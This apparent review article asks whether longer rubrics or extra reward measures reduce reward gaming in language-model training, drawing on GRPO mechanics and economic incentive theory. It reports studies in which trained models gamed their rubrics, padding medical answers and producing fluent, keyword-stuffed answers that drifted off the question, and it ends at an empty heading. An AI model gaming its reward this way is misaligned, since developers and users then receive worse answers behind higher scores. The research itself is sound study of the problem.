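# Does adding more measured objectives reduce reward gaming in rubric-based training?

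## How rubric rewards and scorecards work

Developers use rubric-based training to improve a language model at tasks that have no answer key. They write a rubric, which is a list of requirements, or criteria, that a good response should meet, often with the help of another model. A second language model, the training judge, reads a response and marks each criterion as met or not met. A formula turns the marks into a single number, the rubric reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems whose technical reports point to such criteria, often with only partial documentation.

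Whether a longer rubric is harder to game depends on how the scores on its criteria are combined into a single reward and how that reward changes the model during training.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one at random according to a set of probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, and some procedure scores it. An update then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. Training provides no ideal response to copy, so the score has to convey what the developer wants.

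A raw score is hard to interpret, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments on rubrics, deals with this by comparing responses to the same prompt. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the policy writes a group of responses, a reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

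Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which applies to every token in that response. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model with the same algorithm, used groups of 16. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities, and many training runs add a penalty for differing from an earlier copy of the model.

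Because of the division by the standard deviation, a response can earn more points without having a larger effect on the policy. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group of two responses. If their rewards are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the rewards are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response now satisfies two requirements instead of one. Some systems, including DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division, so the advantages are ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

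### Scoring a response by hand

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever." The following rubric for scoring the reply is invented and far shorter than real ones, but it works the same way. Four criteria have positive weights. The fifth, recommending aspirin, has a negative weight because aspirin is dangerous for feverish children.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
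| Tells the parent that a baby under three months with 38 °C or more needs medical care at once | +4 | met | not met | not met |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | +2 | met | met | met |
| Advises giving fluids | +2 | not met | met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +2 | not met | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 | not met | not met | met |
| Rubric reward | | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

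The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives, a study of medical rubrics, the formula is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W⁺

where m is the number of criteria, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not, and W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights alone. The formula cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. An answer that only advised fluids and aspirin would total −1 and receive 0, so a further mistake would cost it nothing.

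*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) handles penalties differently. It gives the policy credit for each error avoided and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Answers A and B then earn 9/13, or 0.69, and C earns 6/13, or 0.46. An empty reply earns 3/13 because it does not recommend aspirin. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets much the same result by phrasing each pitfall as something the response avoids and giving it a positive weight.

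If A, B and C form one GRPO group under the first formula, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.17. A and B both get an advantage of +0.58, and C gets −1.15. Training therefore reinforces B as strongly as A, although B omits the one piece of advice that could save a life. This happens because additive scoring combines criteria by a weighted sum, so points on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

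The aspirin line is also the only absence criterion of the five. An absence criterion requires correctness or forbids something, and a policy cannot satisfy it by writing more. The other four are presence criteria, which reward a response for including something.

### Why developers use several measures

In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is itself a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Medical advice, scientific explanations and essays can't be checked this way, because their quality depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety all at once. An older solution is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, but these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length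 and formatting. Asking a judge for one overall mark out of ten takes less work, but the mark is vague. Gunjal and colleagues found that their best rubric method improved on using a single overall mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

Developers combine several measures in at least three different ways, and "adding a measure" means something different in each.

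Rubrics written for each prompt are the most flexible. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. They also tried one generic list for all prompts, with items such as concision and correct information. The generic list did worse, and they attributed this to its missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular prompts. Adding a criterion to a prompt's rubric takes a line of text and some of the judge's computing time.

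A reward model with several attribute scores needs more preparation, because a neural network must first learn from rated examples to predict separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained one with 19 attributes. They added a small network that sets the weights according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more when a question invites a dangerous answer and for less when it concerns algebra. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so they amounted to far fewer than 19 independent checks, and the researchers had to subtract a verbosity term from each.

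The third design is a small fixed set of separate rewards, the same for every prompt of a given type. For its first reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* summed two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning inside the required tags. A later stage also rewarded the share of words in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Other sets include a limit on length or a count of bugs. The measures are mostly mechanical, but they can differ greatly in difficulty. A model learns to use tags much sooner than it learns to solve competition problems.

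### Reward gaming and where it comes from

All of these rewards are proxies for what the developer wants, such as sound medical advice. Training maximises a number that is meant to track it. Reward gaming means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls; many papers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the paper, higher reward goes with better responses early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual responses, of which the evaluator has seen few examples, and a higher reward may no longer mean a better response.

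Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward gaming its first formal definition. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if an increase in its expected value can never go with a decrease in the expected true reward. They prove that if the policy may be any rule for choosing actions, including rules that choose at random, two rewards can meet this condition only when one of them is constant, which means that it does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. No useful rubric is therefore unhackable by this definition, however long it is, but rubrics can differ in how much gaming a real training run produces.

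To measure that, researchers need a held-out judge, meaning a stronger or different judge, or a set of criteria, that training never uses. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physician-written criteria kept out of training and applied by a language model. Neither method is a perfect measure of a response's quality. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is good but leaves room for error. Still, a reward that rises while the held-out evaluation stalls or drops is a sign of gaming, and three separate faults can cause it.

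One gap is a quality that no criterion covers. Nothing in the fever rubric above concerns needless procedures, so an answer could recommend a spinal tap for every baby with a fever and lose no points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on real rubrics by inserting an unwarranted, high-risk test into answers to 300 clinical cases. The reward changed by 0.3 points, less than it changed when the researchers paraphrased an answer. Such gaps arise because rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) explains in its instructions for reweighting rubrics. Rubrics therefore have many criteria for what an answer should include and few for what it should leave out, and each extra sentence is another chance to earn points.

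Gaming can also occur when the rubric names the right thing but the training judge gives credit where none is due. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and all three members of their panel rejected it. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response left unstated or unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic, or near the right concept, but didn't make the required claim. Such a judge might pass the first fever criterion for an answer that says only to see a doctor if worried. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further exploits from earlier work, including flattery, self-praise and length.

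Even with a complete rubric and a faultless judge, answers A and B above tie because the combining rule, a weighted sum, gives too much reward for easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Correctly deciding how urgent a case is may earn the same reward as reminding the patient to drink, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no skill. A policy that the researchers trained with a weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not get lost in verbose text. In another of the policy's answers, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

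The cause of a real failure is not always clear. Mahmoud and colleagues observed trained models that scored higher on the rubric but looked worse to judges who didn't use one, and suspected that the rubrics left important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but attributed it to the weighted sum. The cause matters because a new criterion can fill an omission, but it doesn't correct a judge that misreads the existing criteria, and in a weighted sum it may only give the model another easy way to gain points.

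### Scorecards

Employers struggled with the same design problem long before anyone trained a language model. A scorecard is a set of performance measures, financial and non-financial, that an organisation uses together to evaluate or pay people. In 1992, Robert Kaplan and David Norton presented the best-known form, the balanced scorecard, which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial results. Under such a scheme, half of a branch manager's bonus might depend on profit, 30% on customer satisfaction and 20% on staff turnover. Gibbons and Kaplan's *Formal Measures in Informal Management* sets the scorecard against the background of agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to act in its interest. Agency theorists have asked since at least 1979 which measures belong in a formal incentive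 contract.

Rubric-based training closely parallels a scorecard bonus plan. The developer is the principal and the policy is the agent. The criteria correspond to performance measures, the weights in the reward formula to the percentages in the bonus plan, and the training judge to the supervisor who fills in the scorecard. In both settings, the principal rewards what it can measure, which is never exactly what it wants, and the agent tends to put its effort into what is rewarded. Economists describe this tendency with a multi-task model of effort. The parallel is only structural, because a manager also has colleagues, a career and a conscience, and a policy has none of these.

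Researchers disagree about what happens when the principal adds a measure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that using several measures forces a policy to improve on all of them at once, which leaves less room for poor responses to score highly. The economics of multi-task work suggests instead that gaming moves to whatever is still unmeasured, badly judged or over-rewarded. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* represents a third view, that the number of criteria matters less than the rule that combines them.

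## The view that more measures leave less room for gaming

When Kaplan and Norton introduced the balanced scorecard, they were worried about managers who improve one measure at the expense of another. A factory can raise both its output and the share of products that pass inspection the first time by switching to standard products that are easy to make but earn lower margins. A company can bring out new products faster by managing development better, or by releasing only products that barely differ from the old ones. A manager who also sees margins, or the share of sales that comes from new products, can tell a real improvement from one that sacrifices something else. Kaplan and Norton compared the manager to a pilot, who needs to know fuel, airspeed and altitude at the same time to fly safely.

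Applied to pay, the argument is that a shortcut that raises one measure will often lower another, so a person paid on both gains less by taking it. This supports measuring different aspects of performance, not simply adding more measures. Kaplan and Norton thought companies rarely suffer from having too few measures, and they wanted the scorecard to focus managers on a handful.

Wang and colleagues make a similar case for language models. What people want from a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into one score, so very different responses can score the same. A flawed judge may rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally, and training will then favour whichever is easier to produce. An evaluator that scores several aspects explicitly can tell more of these responses apart, which leaves fewer loopholes. The survey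 therefore groups multi-attribute reward models, step-by-step rewards and rubrics as defences against gaming. This argument proposes a mechanism but doesn't test it. It also has an obvious gap, because a weighted sum compresses the separate scores again, which is why answers A and B to the fever question tied at 0.6.

### Congruity

Feltham and Xie formalized the argument in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal can pay only for measures that reflect this effort imperfectly. Congruity is how closely the rewards for different kinds of effort match their true value to the principal.

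A simplified case with two tasks and no noise is enough to show how a second measure helps. The agent puts effort a₁ into the first task and a₂ into the second, at a personal cost of ½(a₁² + a₂²). A unit of effort is worth b₁ to the principal on the first task and b₂ on the second. The performance measure rises by m₁ for each unit of effort on the first task and by m₂ for each unit on the second, and the principal pays v for each point. The agent then does best by choosing

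a₁ = v·m₁ and a₂ = v·m₂

whereas the principal would like a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂. A higher v makes the agent work harder at both tasks, but it can't change the balance between them, which stays at m₁ to m₂. A single measure produces the right balance only if m₁/m₂ equals b₁/b₂.

Suppose a clinic values judging how urgent a case is and giving practical advice equally, so that b₁ = b₂ = 1. If it pays only for items of advice, then m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, and its doctors put no effort into judging urgency. The clinic can then achieve at most 0.5 out of a possible 1, after subtracting the cost of effort. It now adds a measure of patients' recovery, which rises by 2 for each unit of effort on urgency and by 1 for each unit on advice. This measure is also unbalanced, but if the clinic pays ½ per point on both measures, its doctors put one unit of effort into each task, and it achieves the full value of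 1.

The same arithmetic applies to outright gaming. Suppose the second task is padding, which is worth nothing but raises the score as much as useful content does. Rewarding the score then encourages padding as well as content. Another measure can fix this even if nobody values what it measures. If it responds only to padding, the principal can give it a weight of −1, which cancels the reward for padding and leaves only the reward for content.

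An extra measure never makes the best possible contract worse, because the principal can always give it a weight of zero. Feltham and Xie's full model also includes noisy measures and an agent who dislikes risk, so relying on a noisy measure exposes the agent to unwanted risk. An extra measure can still be worth including if it improves congruity or helps filter out noise.

All of this assumes well-chosen weights. If the clinic added the count of advice, at equal weight, to a perfectly congruent measure, advice would be rewarded twice as much as judging urgency, and the best achievable value would fall from 1 to 0.9. Rubric developers seldom derive their weights from such a calculation; Gunjal and colleagues, for example, chose theirs by hand.

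The measures also have to cover every task. If the clinic wants its doctors to avoid needless tests and neither measure responds to that, no choice of weights will lead them to put effort into it. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) examines congruity for the scorecard as a whole. In the linear model above, a scorecard is congruent if some set of weights makes the combined score respond to each task in proportion to the task's value. This generally takes as many measures as tasks, and the measures have to respond to the tasks in different ways, so twenty criteria that all reward thoroughness would count as one measure.

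### When people mistake a measure for the goal

Using several measures may also help for a psychological reason. People who work with a measure every day tend to forget that it stands for something else, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager who tracks customer satisfaction with a survey may come to treat the survey score as the goal.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested whether pay affects people's tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. Participants acted as managers and were paid based on either one measure or several. Those paid on several measures were less likely to make this substitution. This is probably because people can easily replace a vague goal with a single number, but people with several numbers are more likely to remember that none of them is the goal itself.

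That explanation applies poorly to rubric-based training because it assumes a person who knows the strategy, loses sight of it and can be reminded. In the usual set-up, the policy is given neither the developer's aim nor the rubric, and the update uses one number, however many criteria it combines. The formal argument about congruity does not depend on awareness of the strategy, so it is the better guide to how extra criteria might affect a model.

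### Reward models with several scores

The most direct evidence from language models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested reward models rather than rubrics. Their model, SMORM, has a shared neural network with two outputs. One is a single overall score, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and the other is a set of attribute scores, trained on rated responses.

To detect gaming, the researchers used a held-out "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. They optimised the responses of a 2-billion-parameter policy against SMORM and several alternatives, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but draws n responses to a prompt (up to 405 here) and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. When the prompts resembled the reward model's training data, reinforcement learning against an ordinary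 single-score model produced the typical pattern of gaming, in which the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the training reward kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising.

This is evidence of less gaming, but it doesn't support the usual explanation that several scores force a policy to improve on all of them at once. One version of SMORM trained the policy on the overall score alone, and it did about as well as the version that averaged it with the attribute scores. That first policy was no more constrained than it would have been by any other single score. The attributes seem to have improved the judge instead, because a network that has to predict correctness and verbosity separately learns more about what distinguishes responses.

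Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this result. Under their assumptions, a response with a high overall score must also have an average attribute score above some minimum. One assumption is that the two kinds of score are positively related in the training data. The guarantee applies to the attribute scores the network has learned, which may be wrong for an unusual response.

Extra scores helped less when they came from a weak judge. Ratings on several attributes are harder to collect than simple preferences, so reward models trained on them tend to have less data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, a multi-attribute model trained alone scored 55.8 and a single-score model 64.2. Averaging the scores of these separately trained models raised the gold score steadily on prompts unlike the training data, but in best-of-n sampling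 it did worse than using the single-score model alone. Training the two jointly avoided this problem and raised both RewardBench scores, to 71.0 for the single score and 65.4 for the attributes.

The choice of extra measure also mattered. ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length, didn't prevent gaming. On unfamiliar prompts, its gold score fell during reinforcement learning. When the researchers built the reward models on a stronger base model with 7 billion parameters, even the single-score model showed no clear gaming on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still did better. Using a stronger reward model can apparently prevent some of the gaming that adding scores prevents in a weaker one.

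### Adding a second reward in image training

One image-generation study did include the extra measure in the training reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, an automatic check of whether a picture contains the objects a prompt asks for, in the right arrangement. When they used GenEval alone, the models soon learned a shortcut of producing the requested objects with simple or missing backgrounds, since backgrounds don't count toward the GenEval score.

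The researchers then added a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The objects stayed, and the scenes became richer and more natural. Kaplan and Norton would have expected this, since the shortcut that raised one score now lowered another. According to Liang and colleagues, the second reward made gaming milder and delayed it, but with long enough training the shortcuts could still take over. They recommend stopping training early as a safeguard. Models trained on the preference reward also drift towards a few recurring styles and colours.

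It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from what the second reward measured. Rewards that partly conflict slow the model's progress on each one, and a model that has made less progress on a reward has also had less chance to exploit it. In a related experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.50 on GenEval after 300 rounds of training on three equally weighted rewards, compared with 0.64 when it trained on GenEval alone. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 0.92 and 0.98.

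Liang and colleagues found that this kind of delay explained the effect of another common remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty slowed the gaming, but runs with and without it looked similar once they had reached the same reward. For the second reward, they show the difference through sample images and don't report a comparison at equal reward. The samples support the claim that complementary rewards help, but they don't show whether the second reward does more than delay the gaming.

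### Longer rubrics

Measures are easy to add to a rubric, so rubrics should be the easiest place to test whether adding more reduces gaming. A few experiments have varied how much a rubric contains, but most report benchmark scores or the judge's accuracy rather than gaming.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four versions of their medical rubrics and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. It scored 34.9% when trained with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full rubrics. The full rubrics were probably about three times as long, because the medical dataset that the researchers released averages 7.5 criteria per question, of which 31% are essential. Leaving out the pitfall criteria kept the score at 37.2%. Removing the labels that mark how important each criterion is raised it to 38.8%, the highest of the four.

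The comparison suggests that some criteria beyond the essential ones are useful. The researchers think the pitfall criteria added nothing because a language model wrote them, and predicting the mistakes a policy will make takes human expertise. That fits the formal model, in which a measure helps only if it responds to something the existing measures miss. However, the differences are small, and a gap of one or two points may mean little, since what appears to be much the same set-up scores 35.9% instead of 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

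The scores also do not settle whether the longer rubrics reduced gaming. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are a partial check because they were new to the policy. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so any error it made in the policy's favour could raise both the training reward and the HealthBench score. The comparison also includes only final results, without the training reward, so readers cannot see whether reward and quality diverged. Finally, a HealthBench score is a share of criteria met, so an answer that covers more points can score higher.

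*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of rubric sizes. In its method, a model searches the web for facts and common errors relevant to a prompt, then turns its findings into equally weighted criteria. The researchers trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, requesting a different rubric size for each. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test answers to research questions, for which the model has to search. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU test knowledge and reasoning.

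| Criteria requested | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that search tasks benefit from broad rubrics and reasoning tasks from compact ones. Policies trained with the largest rubrics scored best on ResearchQA, and those trained with the smallest scored best on all three reasoning tests. One plausible reason for the ResearchQA result is that the test grades an answer by the points it covers, which is also what long checklists reward during training.

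But the effect of rubric size wasn't consistent. The paper describes the trend on search tasks as monotonic, yet rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria left the model almost eight points below its starting score on ResearchQA. The largest rubrics left it two points below its starting score on MMLU. Some of this is noise, since another model's GPQA score varied between 51.0 and 54.3 when the researchers changed only the number of test questions, but variation of that size wouldn't explain the drop on ResearchQA. The actual rubric sizes are also uncertain, because the scores in the row for 5–8 criteria are identical to those of the paper's standard first-round model, whose rubrics averaged 10.5 criteria.

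Another comparison in the same paper suggests that a rubric's content matters more than its length. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA when trained with rubrics written by GPT-5, which averaged 24 criteria, and 73.2 when trained with rubrics taken from existing benchmarks, which averaged 9.

Mei and colleagues also recorded a clear case of gaming under rubrics with multiple criteria. They had a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, write the rubrics for its own next round of training. Over four rounds, its average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.38, 0.50 and 0.66. Its average score on three search benchmarks was 50.8, 51.3 and 51.1 in the first three rounds, then fell to 22.7 in the fourth. By then it was writing fluent answers that had the format and keywords the judge favored but had little to do with the question. The experiment didn't vary the number of criteria,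 so it can't show whether longer rubrics would have delayed the drop, but it does show that scoring many separate requirements gives little protection when the model being trained also writes them.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found a steadier benefit from generating more candidate rubrics, but only in how often a judge agreed with human preferences. The method shows a model two images and tells it which one people preferred. The model then writes candidate rubrics that explain the preference, and a later step merges the candidates from many such pairs into one rubric. The judge agreed with human preferences in 67.2% of cases without a rubric, 69.8% with a rubric merged from one candidate per pair, and 70.2%, 72.1% and 74.4% with 5, 10 and 20 candidates per pair.

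These numbers are counts of candidate rubrics, each with several criteria, and the final rubric may not grow in proportion. The accuracy figures measure agreement on existing pairs of images, whereas a policy in training produces new images and moves towards whatever the judge overrates. Giving the model that wrote the rubrics examples of human preferences, with reasons, helped far more than adding candidates did. Accuracy rose to 85.0%, although the examples came from the benchmark's own training data and so gave the model some information about the preferences specific to that benchmark.

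The same paper compares image generators trained with and without the rubrics, using the same judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.77 without a rubric and to 0.80 with one, so most of the improvement came from the judge. GenEval scores can't show whether the rubric also prevented the shortcuts that Liang and colleagues observed, because those shortcuts raise GenEval scores.

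No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of criteria and then compared the training reward with a held-out judge's verdict. Such an experiment is hard to design because adding criteria to a normalised weighted sum also reduces the share of the reward that each existing criterion controls, and may change the average difficulty of the criteria and the balance between presence and absence criteria. A fair test would draw shorter and longer rubrics at random from the same pool, to keep the mix of criteria the same, and would use the same training judge throughout. It would compare the policies both at equal levels of training reward and after equal amounts of training, since slower learning could otherwise make a longer rubric look safer.

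## The view that more measures move the gaming elsewhere

The opposing view also rests more on theory than on experiments. It starts from how bonuses affect agents who have several tasks, or one task with several aspects, as most employees do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a bonus makes these agents work harder but also draws their attention towards the part of the job that the principal can measure.

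Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills that standardised tests cover. They thought a fixed salary would do less damage. One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina had given her geography classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

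### When a weak reward beats a strong one

Suppose a school can measure how well a teacher teaches basic skills (task 1) but not higher-order thinking (task 2). One more unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school on the first task and B₂ on the second. C₂₂ is how fast teaching thinking skills becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on basic skills adds to that burden. If test scores contain no random noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured performance simplifies to

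α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The best bonus is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and each unit of basic-skills work displaces 0.6 units of thinking-skills work, the best bonus is 0.4. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative, and a fraction of −0.6 makes the best bonus 1.6, more than the measured work is worth on its own.

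The best bonus can also be zero. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, so will give the job some attention even for a fixed fee, and is willing to divide that attention as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes time spent on punctuality more profitable than time spent on care, so the contractor puts all the attention into punctuality and the homeowner gets nothing of value.

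The result is this extreme because, in that version of the model, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this rules out tasks that support each other. They also find real patterns that fit the milder prediction. For example, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. Employees usually have weaker financial incentives, which leaves more room for unmeasured work such as building goodwill.

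Measuring more can still help. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as competing tasks become harder to measure, so a good measure of quality makes it safer to pay for output. Factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely for this reason. In their theory, the danger lies in strengthening the reward for one part of a job while another part remains unmeasured. An employer can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, but a developer can't divide a single answer this way because its accuracy and concision depend on the same text.

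### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this result to AI. They compare a reward function to a contract, which can't cover every circumstance because nobody can foresee them all and some are too hard to describe or verify. A developer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room.

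Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the argument about weak incentives to self-driving cars. A developer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. The developer may therefore have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have an effect. In some cases, they argue, it is better to leave out an outcome that is easy to measure. For a rubric, this could mean deleting a criterion that the judge marks correctly, because it pulls the policy away from something the rubric can't capture.

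The same paper also gives an argument for adding measures. Economists sometimes advise a principal to sell the firm to the agent, who then has a stake in everything that affects its value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a system that tags photographs on a social network should likewise be rewarded based on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. Many mistakes that no one foresees when writing a list of requirements still affect broad results like these.

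In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The researchers prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the system can earn more reward by shifting resources from it to an attribute the reward includes.

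How much harm this does depends on how far the attributes left out of the reward can fall. The main theorem covers cases in which changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In these cases, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer places equal value on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, or any other pair, the total value rises at first and then falls.

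The theorem applies to any incomplete reward, but the number of measures still matters. Suppose that no attribute in this example can fall below zero and that the reward is the plain sum of the attributes it includes. Optimising one attribute then gives a total value of 10, optimising two gives 14.1, optimising three gives 17.3 and optimising all four gives 20. Each additional measure raises the total value, even though the system still drives any attribute left out to zero.

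Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant the attributes that the reward omits while it improves the others, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep updating the reward, each time to include the attributes where an extra unit of resources would add the most value. They prove that if the system wastes no resources and changes little between updates, this produces steady improvement until the most valuable attributes become equally valuable at the margin.

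### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim of this kind, that reward gaming is a structural result of optimisation and not a bug that developers can fix. They start from five axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions, N in total, such as accuracy and concision.
- The evaluation covers only K of these qualities, where K is smaller than N.
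- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation, since training would otherwise achieve nothing.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.
- An agent with T tools has at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 qualities to get right, where α reflects the share of tool pairs that interact.

The main result needs only the first four. Quality i has a true weight wᵢ, which is its value to the principal, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these effective weights:

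measured quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation. They also assume diminishing returns, so each extra unit of effort on a quality improves it less than the one before.

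They prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than the principal would choose, and that it gets strictly less if both the agent's division of effort and the ideal one give every quality some effort. The outcome is also always worth less to the principal than the best possible one.

The proof depends on relative weights, because doubling every weight would not change how an agent divides a fixed budget. For an unmeasured quality, the ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ. For a measured quality, the ratio is higher because the reward adds to the effective weight. Suppose an unmeasured quality received more effort than in the ideal division, despite having the lowest ratio. At the agent's optimum, one more unit of effort must bring the same return on every quality, so every other quality would also have to receive more than its ideal amount. The total would then exceed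 the budget, which is impossible.

### A worked example

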